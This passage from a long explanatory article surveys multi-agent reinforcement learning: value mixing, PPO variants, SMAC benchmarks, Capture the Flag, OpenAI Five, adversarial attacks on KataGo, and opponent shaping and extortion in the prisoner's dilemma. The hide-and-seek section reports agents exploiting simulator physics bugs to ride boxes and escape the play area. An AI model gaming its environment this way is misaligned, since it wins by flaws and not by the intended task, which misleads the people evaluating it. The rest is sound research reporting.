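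An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), assumes that the team's value is the sum of the individual scores. This works for the marines above, whose contributions add up, but not for an enemy that dies only if both fire. Suppose the return is 10 if both fire and 0 otherwise. The closest sum gives 7.5 to firing together, 2.5 to each single shot and −2.5 to none. If the team also had a safe option worth 8, it would choose that option even though firing together returns 10.

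QMIX requires only that the team's value never falls when an individual score rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

If each agent then picks its own highest-scoring action, Q_tot is also at its highest, so the program never has to search through all the joint actions.

1. The agents' networks score the actions they took in a stored battle.
2. A mixing network combines the scores into Q_tot. Its weights can't be negative, which guarantees the condition above. Other networks set those weights from the full state of the battlefield, so an agent's score can count for more in some situations than in others.
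3. The program compares Q_tot with the target r + γ max Q_tot′, where Q_tot′ is the team's value at the next step.
4. The error passes back through the mixing network to every agent's network. An agent whose score had more weight gets a larger share of the correction.

After training, the program discards the mixing network. QMIX can represent the example of the enemy that takes two shots, because firing never makes the result worse. It can't fully represent situations where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Suppose two enemies, left and right, are each one shot from death. The marines earn 20 if they choose different targets and 10 if they choose the same one. If they try all four combinations equally often, the closest monotonic fit gives 20 to one way of splitting up and 13.3 to the other three combinations, including the other split, which also earns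 20. The marines would still choose well here, even though three of the four estimates are wrong.

In the 2019 tests, QMIX had the best overall results. With 27 marines against 30, it won 49% of battles, while COMA, VDN and independent Q-learning won none. But it won only 3% of battles with six hydralisks (ranged units) against eight zealots (melee fighters), and 1% on *corridor*.

### PPO: small steps and no explicit credit

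PPO doesn't try to work out who contributed what. It limits how far a policy can move in response to any one batch of experience. Let ρ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the probability when the agent took it. The actor maximises

L(θ) = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

where A is the estimated advantage and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose B fired with probability 0.5, the advantage was positive and ε is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. If the advantage was negative, the gain stops at 0.4. Taking the smaller of the two terms ensures that the limit applies only to improvements: if an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the objective still pushes it back.

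*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compared IPPO, whose critic receives only local information, with MAPPO, whose critic also receives information about the whole battlefield. With each method, all the agents in SMAC share one actor network and one critic network.

At the time, many researchers thought PPO needed too much data for this work, because it discards its data after each update. Yu and colleagues tuned PPO and QMIX with equally large searches over settings and trained each for up to 10 million steps. The table gives the median win rate over six training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. "Trimmed" means that the critic's input includes only one copy of any information found in both the global state and the agent's own observation.

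| Map | MAPPO, trimmed | MAPPO, untrimmed | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines v 6 | 89.1 (2.5) | 88.3 (1.2) | 87.5 (2.3) | 75.8 (3.7) |
| 27 marines v 30 | 93.8 (2.4) | 85.9 (3.8) | 69.5 (11.8) | 39.1 (9.8) |
| 6 hydralisks v 8 zealots | 88.3 (3.7) | 85.9 (30.9) | 84.4 (33.3) | 9.4 (2.0) |
| *Corridor* | 100 (1.2) | 98.4 (0.8) | 98.4 (3.1) | 84.4 (2.5) |

The critic's input mattered most in the battle of 27 marines against 30, where the best MAPPO version beat IPPO by 24 points. On the other 22 maps, the two were within four points. The medians don't show that IPPO did badly in some runs with the hydralisks, where its standard deviation was 33 points. Trimmed MAPPO was reliable there.

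Training settings mattered a great deal. QMIX won 84% of games on *corridor* here and 1% in 2019, so part of any gap between methods may reflect tuning. MAPPO did worse when it reused each batch of data too often or had a loose limit on its updates. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping this limit, ε, below 0.2. They suggest that small updates help because each agent's teammates change more slowly, which reduces non-stationarity.

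### When a wider view helps the critic

Lyu and colleagues proved that, compared with a perfect local critic, a perfect centralised critic leaves the average gradient unchanged and never makes it less noisy, which makes IPPO's results less surprising. In the marine example, whether the centralised critic adds noise depends on how the marines' shots combine. If the shots simply add up, COMA and a perfect local critic that estimates Q both give B −2 for wandering, whatever A does. If the enemy dies only when both fire, COMA's signal for B depends on what A does, as in the game of ones, and is noisier than the local critic's.

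Critics are imperfect in practice, and a local critic tends to estimate values less accurately when data is limited. Choosing a critic therefore means trading bias against variance. With 27 marines spread over a battlefield, a critic given only one marine's surroundings probably lacks too much information, which would explain why MAPPO did better there.

A critic given only the current global state can also bias the gradient, as *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves. Two battles may reach the same state even though a marine has spotted the enemy's flank in only one of them. The marine will act differently in each, but the critic gives both the same value. A critic given both the state and the agents' histories avoids this bias and often does well, despite having the highest variance in theory. Yu and colleagues' results fit this. State-only critics did worse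 on the harder maps, and adding the agent's own observation helped, although the observation also supplied simpler information missing from the state, such as which actions were available.

### Winning by the clock

By 2022 the best methods won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested how much those wins depended on observing the battle. Ellis and colleagues trained MAPPO agents whose actors received only the time step and their own identity number, though the critic still received the full state during training. Such an agent can learn a fixed sequence of moves, such as "walk east for five steps, then attack enemy 3", but can't react to what happens. On maps where these agents fell short, Ellis and colleagues tried the same restriction with QMIX.

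The blind MAPPO agents did as well as sighted agents on four maps. They also won often with 27 marines against 30, though clearly less often than sighted agents. Neither method could learn a good blind policy on four maps, including *corridor* and the hydralisk battle. Blind agents could win at least some of the time on the other maps.

This was possible because every battle on a map began with the same units in the same places, against a scripted enemy. A team that found a winning sequence of actions could repeat it with little change. The sequence might still be hard to find and might include concentrated fire, so the wins showed that the methods could search well, but not that agents had learned to respond to one another.

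SMACv2 changes the original SMAC by drawing each team's unit types at random, placing the units at random, and giving each type its real sight and attack ranges, subject to a minimum attack range, instead of the same ranges for all types. Some battles start with the two armies in mirrored positions, and others start with the enemy surrounding the team. Blind agents failed on every map. QMIX and MAPPO won about half their battles when the armies were equal and very few when 20 units faced 23. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so the centralised critic again added little.

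Random battles force agents to observe their surroundings but not to rely on what a teammate knows, because nearby units see much the same things and an agent can usually just attack whatever is in range. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a separate challenge in which the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it within range, but its teammates may never see it. Six agents fight five enemies, and the teammates have to infer where to shoot from what the first agent does. The agents came close to solving some of these battles when everyone could see every enemy in range, but struggled when only the first agent to spot an enemy was sure to see it.

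### Do the benchmarks require memory and coordination?

Researchers have since asked the same question about other environments. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and all share a reward for correct predictions. Agents see only their neighbours' previous actions. IPPO agents scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without it. Agents that received no observations, not even the time, still scored about 9, because the team could settle on fixed actions that were easy to predict.

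The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed their own patterns, and scores fell to between 4 and 5 for every kind of agent. They also trained new agents with such partners from the start, beginning each pattern at a random point. Agents with memory learned to recognise the patterns, those without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The same learning method could produce either a convention that broke down with unfamiliar partners or a policy that responded to its partners, depending on what the game required.

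They also ran IPPO on three existing benchmarks. Memory gave no real advantage in the card game Hanabi and made results worse in MABrax, where each agent controls part of a robot's body. It helped considerably in a five-unit battle in SMAX, a faster remake of SMAC that includes both the original and the randomised maps.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 37 scenarios, using IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory. It measured four things:

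- **Memory:** whether agents with memory earned reliably more and used it in choosing actions.
- **Teammate's information:** whether what one agent has seen and done helps predict another's action, beyond what the other agent's own history reveals.
- **Simultaneous coordination:** whether two agents' actions at the same moment are related in ways that their current observations don't explain.
- **Coordination over time:** whether one agent's past helps predict another's next action, beyond the other's own past.

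The table shows how many scenarios met each test.

| Environment | Scenarios | Memory | Teammate's information | Simultaneous | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle world | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
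| **Total** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

Only the particle world passed all four tests in every scenario. The coordination test is lenient, because a scenario passes if any agent trained by any of the methods exceeds what shuffled data would give. The coordination counts also describe only what trained agents did, and a team may coordinate in a game it could have won without coordinating.

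Memory helped on all nine original maps in SMAX. This may be compatible with the success of blind agents in SMAC, though the two results seem to conflict. Ellis and colleagues' blind agents had a clock, and an agent with memory can keep track of time, while an agent that sees only the present moment may not be able to. A teammate's information mattered in two thirds of scenarios on both the original and the randomised maps. The randomised maps change only the armies. The rule that hides enemies from teammates belongs to the separate challenge, which the 2026 study did not test.

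MAPPO had a higher median return than IPPO on 11 of the 12 SMAX maps, but the differences were mostly small. On the map with two stalkers and three zealots per side, using MAPPO instead of IPPO raised the return by 0.009, while adding memory raised it by 1.241.

### IPPO with an unfamiliar teammate

If IPPO agents rely on conventions with their training partners, they should do worse with new partners. LeRoy and Kolb (2025) tested this in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, using HeMAC, an environment where drones chase moving targets and observers help find them. They trained one team with IPPO and another with partners that changed between episodes and used three different learning algorithms. In the test, they randomly replaced one team member in each episode with an agent trained by a fourth algorithm.

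The IPPO team averaged 125 points with its own members and 129 with the newcomer. The team with varied partners averaged 153 and 175, after three times as much training in total. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that IPPO generalises about as well as the more elaborate method. They suggest that an IPPO agent can't become too dependent on any one way of playing because its teammates keep changing as they learn.

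The evidence for this is weak. With the newcomer, the standard deviations were 154 and 180 points, larger than the averages, so the test could have missed a substantial difference. HeMAC may also give agents little reason to develop conventions. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it automatically, so they don't need to agree on a signal with the observer.

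## Capture the Flag, hide-and-seek and Dota 2: teams trained by competing

In SMAC the enemy follows a fixed script, so a team that can beat it has little left to learn. If the enemy is another learning team, each improvement on one side creates a new problem for the other. Teammates also win and lose together, so they have a reason to cooperate even without a direct reward for it.

### Capture the Flag: thirty agents and their own rewards

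Capture the Flag is a team game within Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play a version of it in teams of two. Each team has a flag at its base. Players pick up the enemy flag by touching it, and score by carrying it home and touching their own flag, which must be at their base. They can also tag opponents, who drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. If both teammates attack, they leave their own flag unguarded, and they can't score while the enemy has it.

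Each agent receives only its own screen image, 84 × 84 pixels, 15 times a second. It chooses among 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging, and it can't send messages. The maps change from game to game, so an agent can't memorise a route the way blind SMAC teams memorised a sequence of moves.

A game lasts 4,500 steps, and agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. Quake also registers 13 kinds of event during play, such as picking up the flag, tagging its carrier or a teammate scoring. The game's own scoring system gives a player 6 points for a capture, 5 for a teammate's capture and 1 for picking up the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues instead let each agent develop its own values for the 13 events, and they call these values the agent's internal reward.

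1. Thirty agents start with random networks. Each has its own random values for the events, positive for good events and negative for bad ones.
2. For each game, the program picks one agent and then three others, preferring those of similar strength. It splits the four into two teams at random.
3. Each agent learns from its own view of the game with an actor-critic method, using its internal reward.
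4. From time to time, the program compares two agents. A losing agent copies the better one's network, event values and learning settings. Each copied value then has a small chance of moving up or down by 20%.

In step 3, an agent learns to earn more internal reward, but its survival in step 4 depends on winning. Event values that lead an agent to collect points without winning therefore tend to disappear. Early in training, picking up the enemy flag had a high value. Later that value fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

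The program measures strength with Elo ratings, a system from chess. It adds up the ratings of each team's members and predicts

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_blue − R_red)/400))

A pair whose members are each rated 100 points above their opponents has a combined lead of 200 points and should win 76% of the time. When choosing players for a game, the program gives the most weight to agents with an even chance of beating the first player. An agent that the first player would beat 75% of the time gets about a third of that weight, and one it would beat 90% of the time gets about 6%. Most games are therefore close enough for both sides to learn from them.

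This is population training with teammates and opponents drawn from the same pool. An agent's teammate in one game may be its opponent in the next, so a private convention with one teammate is of little use. But copying makes the agents more alike, and Jaderberg and colleagues list as a limitation the difficulty of keeping the population varied.

To see how well the agents worked together, the researchers removed the opponents and let two copies of the same agent collect flags on new maps:

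| Training in Capture the Flag | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, Quake's points | 9 |
| Population, Quake's points | 14 |
| Population, evolved internal rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a second, slower memory network | 37 |

Agents that had trained only on this opponent-free task scored 44, so most of the skill needed for it came from competing. The test doesn't isolate teamwork, because two agents that find their way faster will also collect more flags. Changes in behaviour during training give stronger hints of teamwork. Agents often followed a teammate midway through training but rarely did so later, and they defended their home base most often towards the end. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (*Capture the Flag*, 2019) attribute the decline in following to agents learning to complement each other.

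### Forty people in the tournament

Forty people with experience of first-person games took part, in five groups of eight. After two practice games against scripted bots, each person played seven games, with teammates and opponents drawn at random from the other people and two kinds of trained agent. The maps were new to everyone. The players didn't know which kinds of agent they were playing with, and they couldn't talk to one another.

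Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then they won only 5% of games. Although the agents had trained only with other agents, they could at least play usefully with a human teammate.

In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. This may partly reflect skill, since a teammate who keeps bringing back flags is likely to seem helpful. The ban on talking also removed one way for people to be good partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), which studied 241 people playing Hanabi, found that an agent's skill at playing with other agents doesn't guarantee that people will like it as a teammate.

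Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses. They could talk to each other, and they played repeatedly against the same two agents on one complicated map that the agents had never seen. After six hours they could win consistently by mapping the routes the agents usually took and coordinating their own runs to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they found no such strategy, and even after twelve hours of practice in total they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

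### Did the agents win through faster reactions?

The agents had obvious physical advantages at close range, though people were better at long range:

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time from seeing an opponent to trying to tag it | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Tag attempts that hit | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

To test the effect of aim, Jaderberg and colleagues discarded some of the agents' successful tags without retraining the agents. At 40% accuracy, which is below the human level, the agents still won 90% of games against scripted bots, compared with 100% at their normal accuracy. At about human accuracy, they beat the same bots more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was similar to people's, so aim accounted for some of their superiority.

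To control for reaction time, the researchers trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay comparable with reported reaction times of video game players. Strong human players won 21% of games against these agents, intermediate players 12% and the testers 30%. This is the better control because the agents had learned to play with the delay. They tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often, so their remaining advantage came mainly from how they played for the flags.

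### Hide-and-seek: an arms race with boxes and ramps

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) introduced a hide-and-seek game with useful objects but no reward for using them, whereas the rules of Capture the Flag define the flag's purpose. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move through a simulated three-dimensional world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

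Seekers can't move for the first 40% of each episode. After that, all hiders get +1 while no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. The agents learned through self-play, using PPO and a centralised critic. Each new strategy exposed a weakness in the one before:

| Episodes so far | New strategy | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away | |
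| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | Chasing |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | Shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | Ramps |
| About 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter | Locked ramps |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Riding on boxes |

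Hiders often fetched separate boxes when building a shelter. When they also had to lock the spare boxes, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. This is evidence that they divided the work, though the number of boxes locked grew far less than the team size.

Agents can ride boxes because a flaw in the simulation lets them move themselves without touching the ground, and a box they are holding beneath them moves too. Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies to emerge after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Agents also exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders escaped from the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. Competition rewards anything that beats the other team, so agents learn to exploit bugs as well as to use ramps sensibly.

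Fewer stages appeared when the world had less random variation, and agents trained on small batches of data never reached the fourth stage. Baker and colleagues doubted that the game would produce more than these six stages.

The skills were closely tied to the game as well. The researchers retrained the agents on five new tasks in the same world and compared them with untrained agents and agents previously rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks. They learned the task of building a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than untrained agents, despite having built shelters in millions of episodes.

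### OpenAI Five: the same idea at a much larger scale

Dota 2 is a commercial game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a hero with special abilities, try to destroy a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which an agent makes about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five copies of one network trained with PPO. The team played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest. It played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months, according to OpenAI's announcement *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (2019).

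Five heroes that share every reward face the credit assignment problem. If each hero earns only its own rewards, it may ignore the team. Berner and colleagues used a setting called team spirit, τ, to move between the two:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average and rᵢ is the reward hero i learns from. Suppose one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing. With τ at 0, these rewards don't change. With τ at 0.3, the first hero gets 3.8 and each of the others gets 0.3, and with τ at 1, all five get 1. Low values of τ make learning less noisy early on, when heroes are still learning to fight. The final aim is the team's success, so the researchers raised τ as training progressed. They also subtracted the average of the enemies' rewards from each hero's reward, so the two teams' rewards summed to zero.

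In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, Dota's main championship. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Both events used a reduced version of Dota. Against OG, the system could play 17 of the 117 heroes, some items were unavailable, and scripts decided which items to buy. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the typical human time of about 250, and it received all the visible information at once, while a person has to click around the map to see it.

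One match is weak evidence of how a system handles unusual opponents, so OpenAI opened its Dota 2 system to the public for four days. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. These wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play had begun. Excluding those, it won 4,075 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 victories, so at least one team beat it more than once.

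The same method could also produce a much stronger system than the one that beat the champions. The researchers trained a second system from scratch, using the final settings and about a fifth of the computation, and it won over 98% of its games against the final version of the first system.

In a separate trial, people and agents played on the same team. OpenAI reports that this worked without any training with people, and that testers felt supported by the agents and learned from them. The announcement gives no win rates for these teams and no comparison with human teammates, so it is much weaker evidence of cooperation than the Capture the Flag tournament. Dota 2 also makes one part of teamwork easier by automatically showing players what their teammates see.

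### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

A system with a long winning record against people can still have serious weaknesses. Littman had exposed such weaknesses in his soccer-playing agents by training challengers against them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used the same approach to expose weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

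KataGo learned mainly through self-play. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger. The attackers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

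The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule added, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

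The second adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million steps, the adversary still won 72%. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, because it learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since beaten several Go programs the same way.

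KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries:

| Defence | Adversary's wins | Search steps per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | 65% with a ring, 91% with a new trick | 4,096 and 512 |
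| More such practice, May 2024 version | 56% with a ring | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% for the last attacker, 81% for a newly trained one | 65,536 and 512 |

In the new trick, KataGo gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that program too.

The defences helped against attacks the programs had already encountered. KataGo's original adversary stopped winning, and the program trained over nine rounds beat most of its earlier attackers. But small changes to the ring, which make little difference to a human player, broke the defence again. The newly trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defended program's computation.

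Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the blind spot, because a program that plays only copies of itself meets opponents that share the blind spot and don't exploit it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a varied population might produce more robust players, but they didn't test this. The Capture the Flag agents trained in such a population, and two people still learned to beat them on a fixed map. The public Dota games were a less demanding test than the Go experiments, because players had only four days and couldn't train an adversary against a frozen copy of the program.

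### Opponents for ordinary players

OpenAI switched its Dota system off on April 22, 2019, the day after the public games ended. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) still presents it as a landmark alongside AlphaStar, a 2019 system that reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II. The review also describes a more everyday demand for artificial players to fill empty places when people drop out or when finding a match takes too long. A game company may not want these players to win as often as possible.

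The battle game PUBG: Battlegrounds began adding computer-controlled opponents to some matches in 2020 because newcomers kept losing to experienced players. The bots were slightly worse than the average person, and players knew that some opponents were bots but couldn't tell which ones. Play time then rose by about 50% and team play by about 28%, according to a study summarised in the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (July 2026). The researchers argue that winning more often gave people the confidence to join their friends.

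The university describes the bots only as AI-controlled, so they may have learned to play or followed a script. The study is therefore evidence about how people respond to beatable opponents, and it can't be counted as a success for reinforcement learning. Its measure of cooperation also differs from the one in Capture the Flag, because the bots were opponents and the extra teamwork was between people.

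## The repeated prisoner's dilemma between learning agents

Unlike teammates in Dota 2, the players in a prisoner's dilemma keep their own payoffs, and each gains by defecting. If the same two players meet again and again, though, each can reward the other's cooperation and punish its defection. Most of the experiments below use this version of the game:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
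| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.

The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With a discount factor of 0.96, a player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner gets a return of 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. Always defecting returns 2, and alternating between defection and cooperation returns about 13. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone gives up reward and gets nothing back.

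Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium if the players know the number of rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

### Why independent learners defect

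A simplified case shows why learning tends to lead to the bad equilibrium. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability c in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p if agent 2 cooperated in the last round, and q if it defected. Ignoring discounting, the slope of agent 2's average payoff as c rises is

2(p − q) − 1

Let p be the probability that agent 1 cooperates after agent 2 cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates after agent 2 defects. Agent 2 gives up 1 point when it cooperates and gets back 2(p − q) on average through agent 1's response. It will learn to cooperate only if its cooperation makes agent 1 at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Agents with random starting policies rarely respond that strongly, and agent 1 has no immediate reason to begin doing so. Because agent 2's moves don't depend on agent 1's, agent 1 gains 1 point every time it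 defects, so both p and q fall. Both agents end up defecting, and neither can then gain by changing its policy alone.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of independent learners, which they call naive learners. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, the average payoff was 0.02 per round, barely above mutual defection. (Their payoffs are 2 lower than those in the table, so the figures here add 2.)

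### LOLA: anticipating the other agent's next update

Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, lets an agent take account of its effect on the other's learning. A naive learner adjusts its parameters θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²), its return against the other agent's current policy. A LOLA agent instead raises V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after the other agent has taken one naive learning step, Δθ² = η∇V², where the gradient is with respect to θ² and η is the step size. For small steps this gives the update

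θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∂V¹/∂θ¹ + δη · (∂V¹/∂θ²) · (∂²V² / ∂θ¹∂θ²)

where δ is the LOLA agent's own step size. The middle term is ordinary learning. The last term multiplies how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes by how much agent 1 can alter the direction of that change.

In the simplified case, let c, p and q start at 0.5 and η be 0.25. Ordinary learning pushes both p and q down at a rate of 0.5. Agent 1 gains at a rate of 2 as c rises. Increasing p raises agent 2's slope at a rate of 2, and increasing q lowers it at the same rate. The last term is therefore 0.25 × 2 × 2 = +1 for p and −1 for q. The total is +0.5 for p and −1.5 for q, so agent 1 learns to return cooperation and punish defection. Once p − q passes 0.5, agent 2's learning will favour cooperation.

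Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 per round, and most learned something close to tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this result surprised the researchers. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent playing a naive learner earned 0.72 while the naive learner earned 0.46, and two LOLA agents playing each other earned 0.96 each. Either player therefore gains by switching to LOLA.

The LOLA update requires the other agent's parameters and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the first requirement by having each agent estimate the other's policy from its behaviour. They tested this in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took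 were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, and about 60% when they estimated them.

The assumption about the learning rule is harder to remove. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt, and suggests it may be why LOLA can move agents away from stable solutions. Foerster and colleagues tried an agent that correctly assumes its opponent uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it earned 0.83, less than the 0.96 it would have earned by using LOLA too.

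Later methods for influencing another agent's learning, known as opponent shaping, rely less on such assumptions. One of them, Advantage Alignment, changes only the advantage in an actor-critic method. In the form given in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), agent i's advantage at time t against one other agent, j, becomes

A*ᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ · [ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k) ] · Aⱼ(t)

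where the sum covers all earlier steps k, and β sets the strength of the effect. If agent i has recently done better than usual, the extra term favours actions that help j. If it has done worse, the term favours actions that hurt j. This builds in a form of reciprocity, and it works with PPO and with more than two agents.

### Extortion

An agent that can shape a learner doesn't have to treat it fairly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can force an opponent to accept an unequal split. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The extorter's chance of cooperating depends only on the last round:

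| Last round (extorter, victim) | Chance of cooperating | Change since last round | Extorter's payoff minus 1 | Victim's payoff minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperated, defected | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | 4 |
| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the victim always cooperates, and let x be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates. In the long run x stays constant, so

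x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x)

which gives 4x = 7(1 − x), or x = 7/11. The extorter gets 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the other 4/11, an average of (21 + 20)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The victim gets 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91.

The extorter's gain above 1 is 30/11 and the victim's is 10/11, a ratio of three to one. The same ratio holds whatever the victim does. In every row, the change in the third column is 1/26 of the extorter's payoff minus 1, less three times the victim's payoff minus 1. When both cooperated, for example, (2 − 3 × 2)/26 = −2/13. The extorter's chance of cooperating can't keep rising or falling forever, so these changes average zero over a long game. With average payoffs s_X for the extorter and s_Y for the victim, it follows that

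s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)

The victim can raise its own payoff only by raising the extorter's three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated victims that changed their strategies in small steps to increase their own scores, against an extorter demanding a ratio of five to one. Every victim ended up with 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94, the same scores that full cooperation would give. A victim that understands the situation might refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their scores, hoping that the extorter will reduce its demand. This can't work if the extorter never changes its strategy.

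People can also give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer strategies. When the games were long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, an extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one. By the end, more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

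However, extorters do badly against one another. If both players use the strategy above, each one's gain must be three times the other's, so both gains are zero and both players get a payoff of 1.

### From extortion to cooperation

Two fixed extorters are stuck, but two that keep learning may not be. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, used this difference to explain how selfish agents come to cooperate. They compared naive learners with learning-aware agents, which maximise their total return over a series of games while the opponent updates its policy between games. The explanation has three steps:

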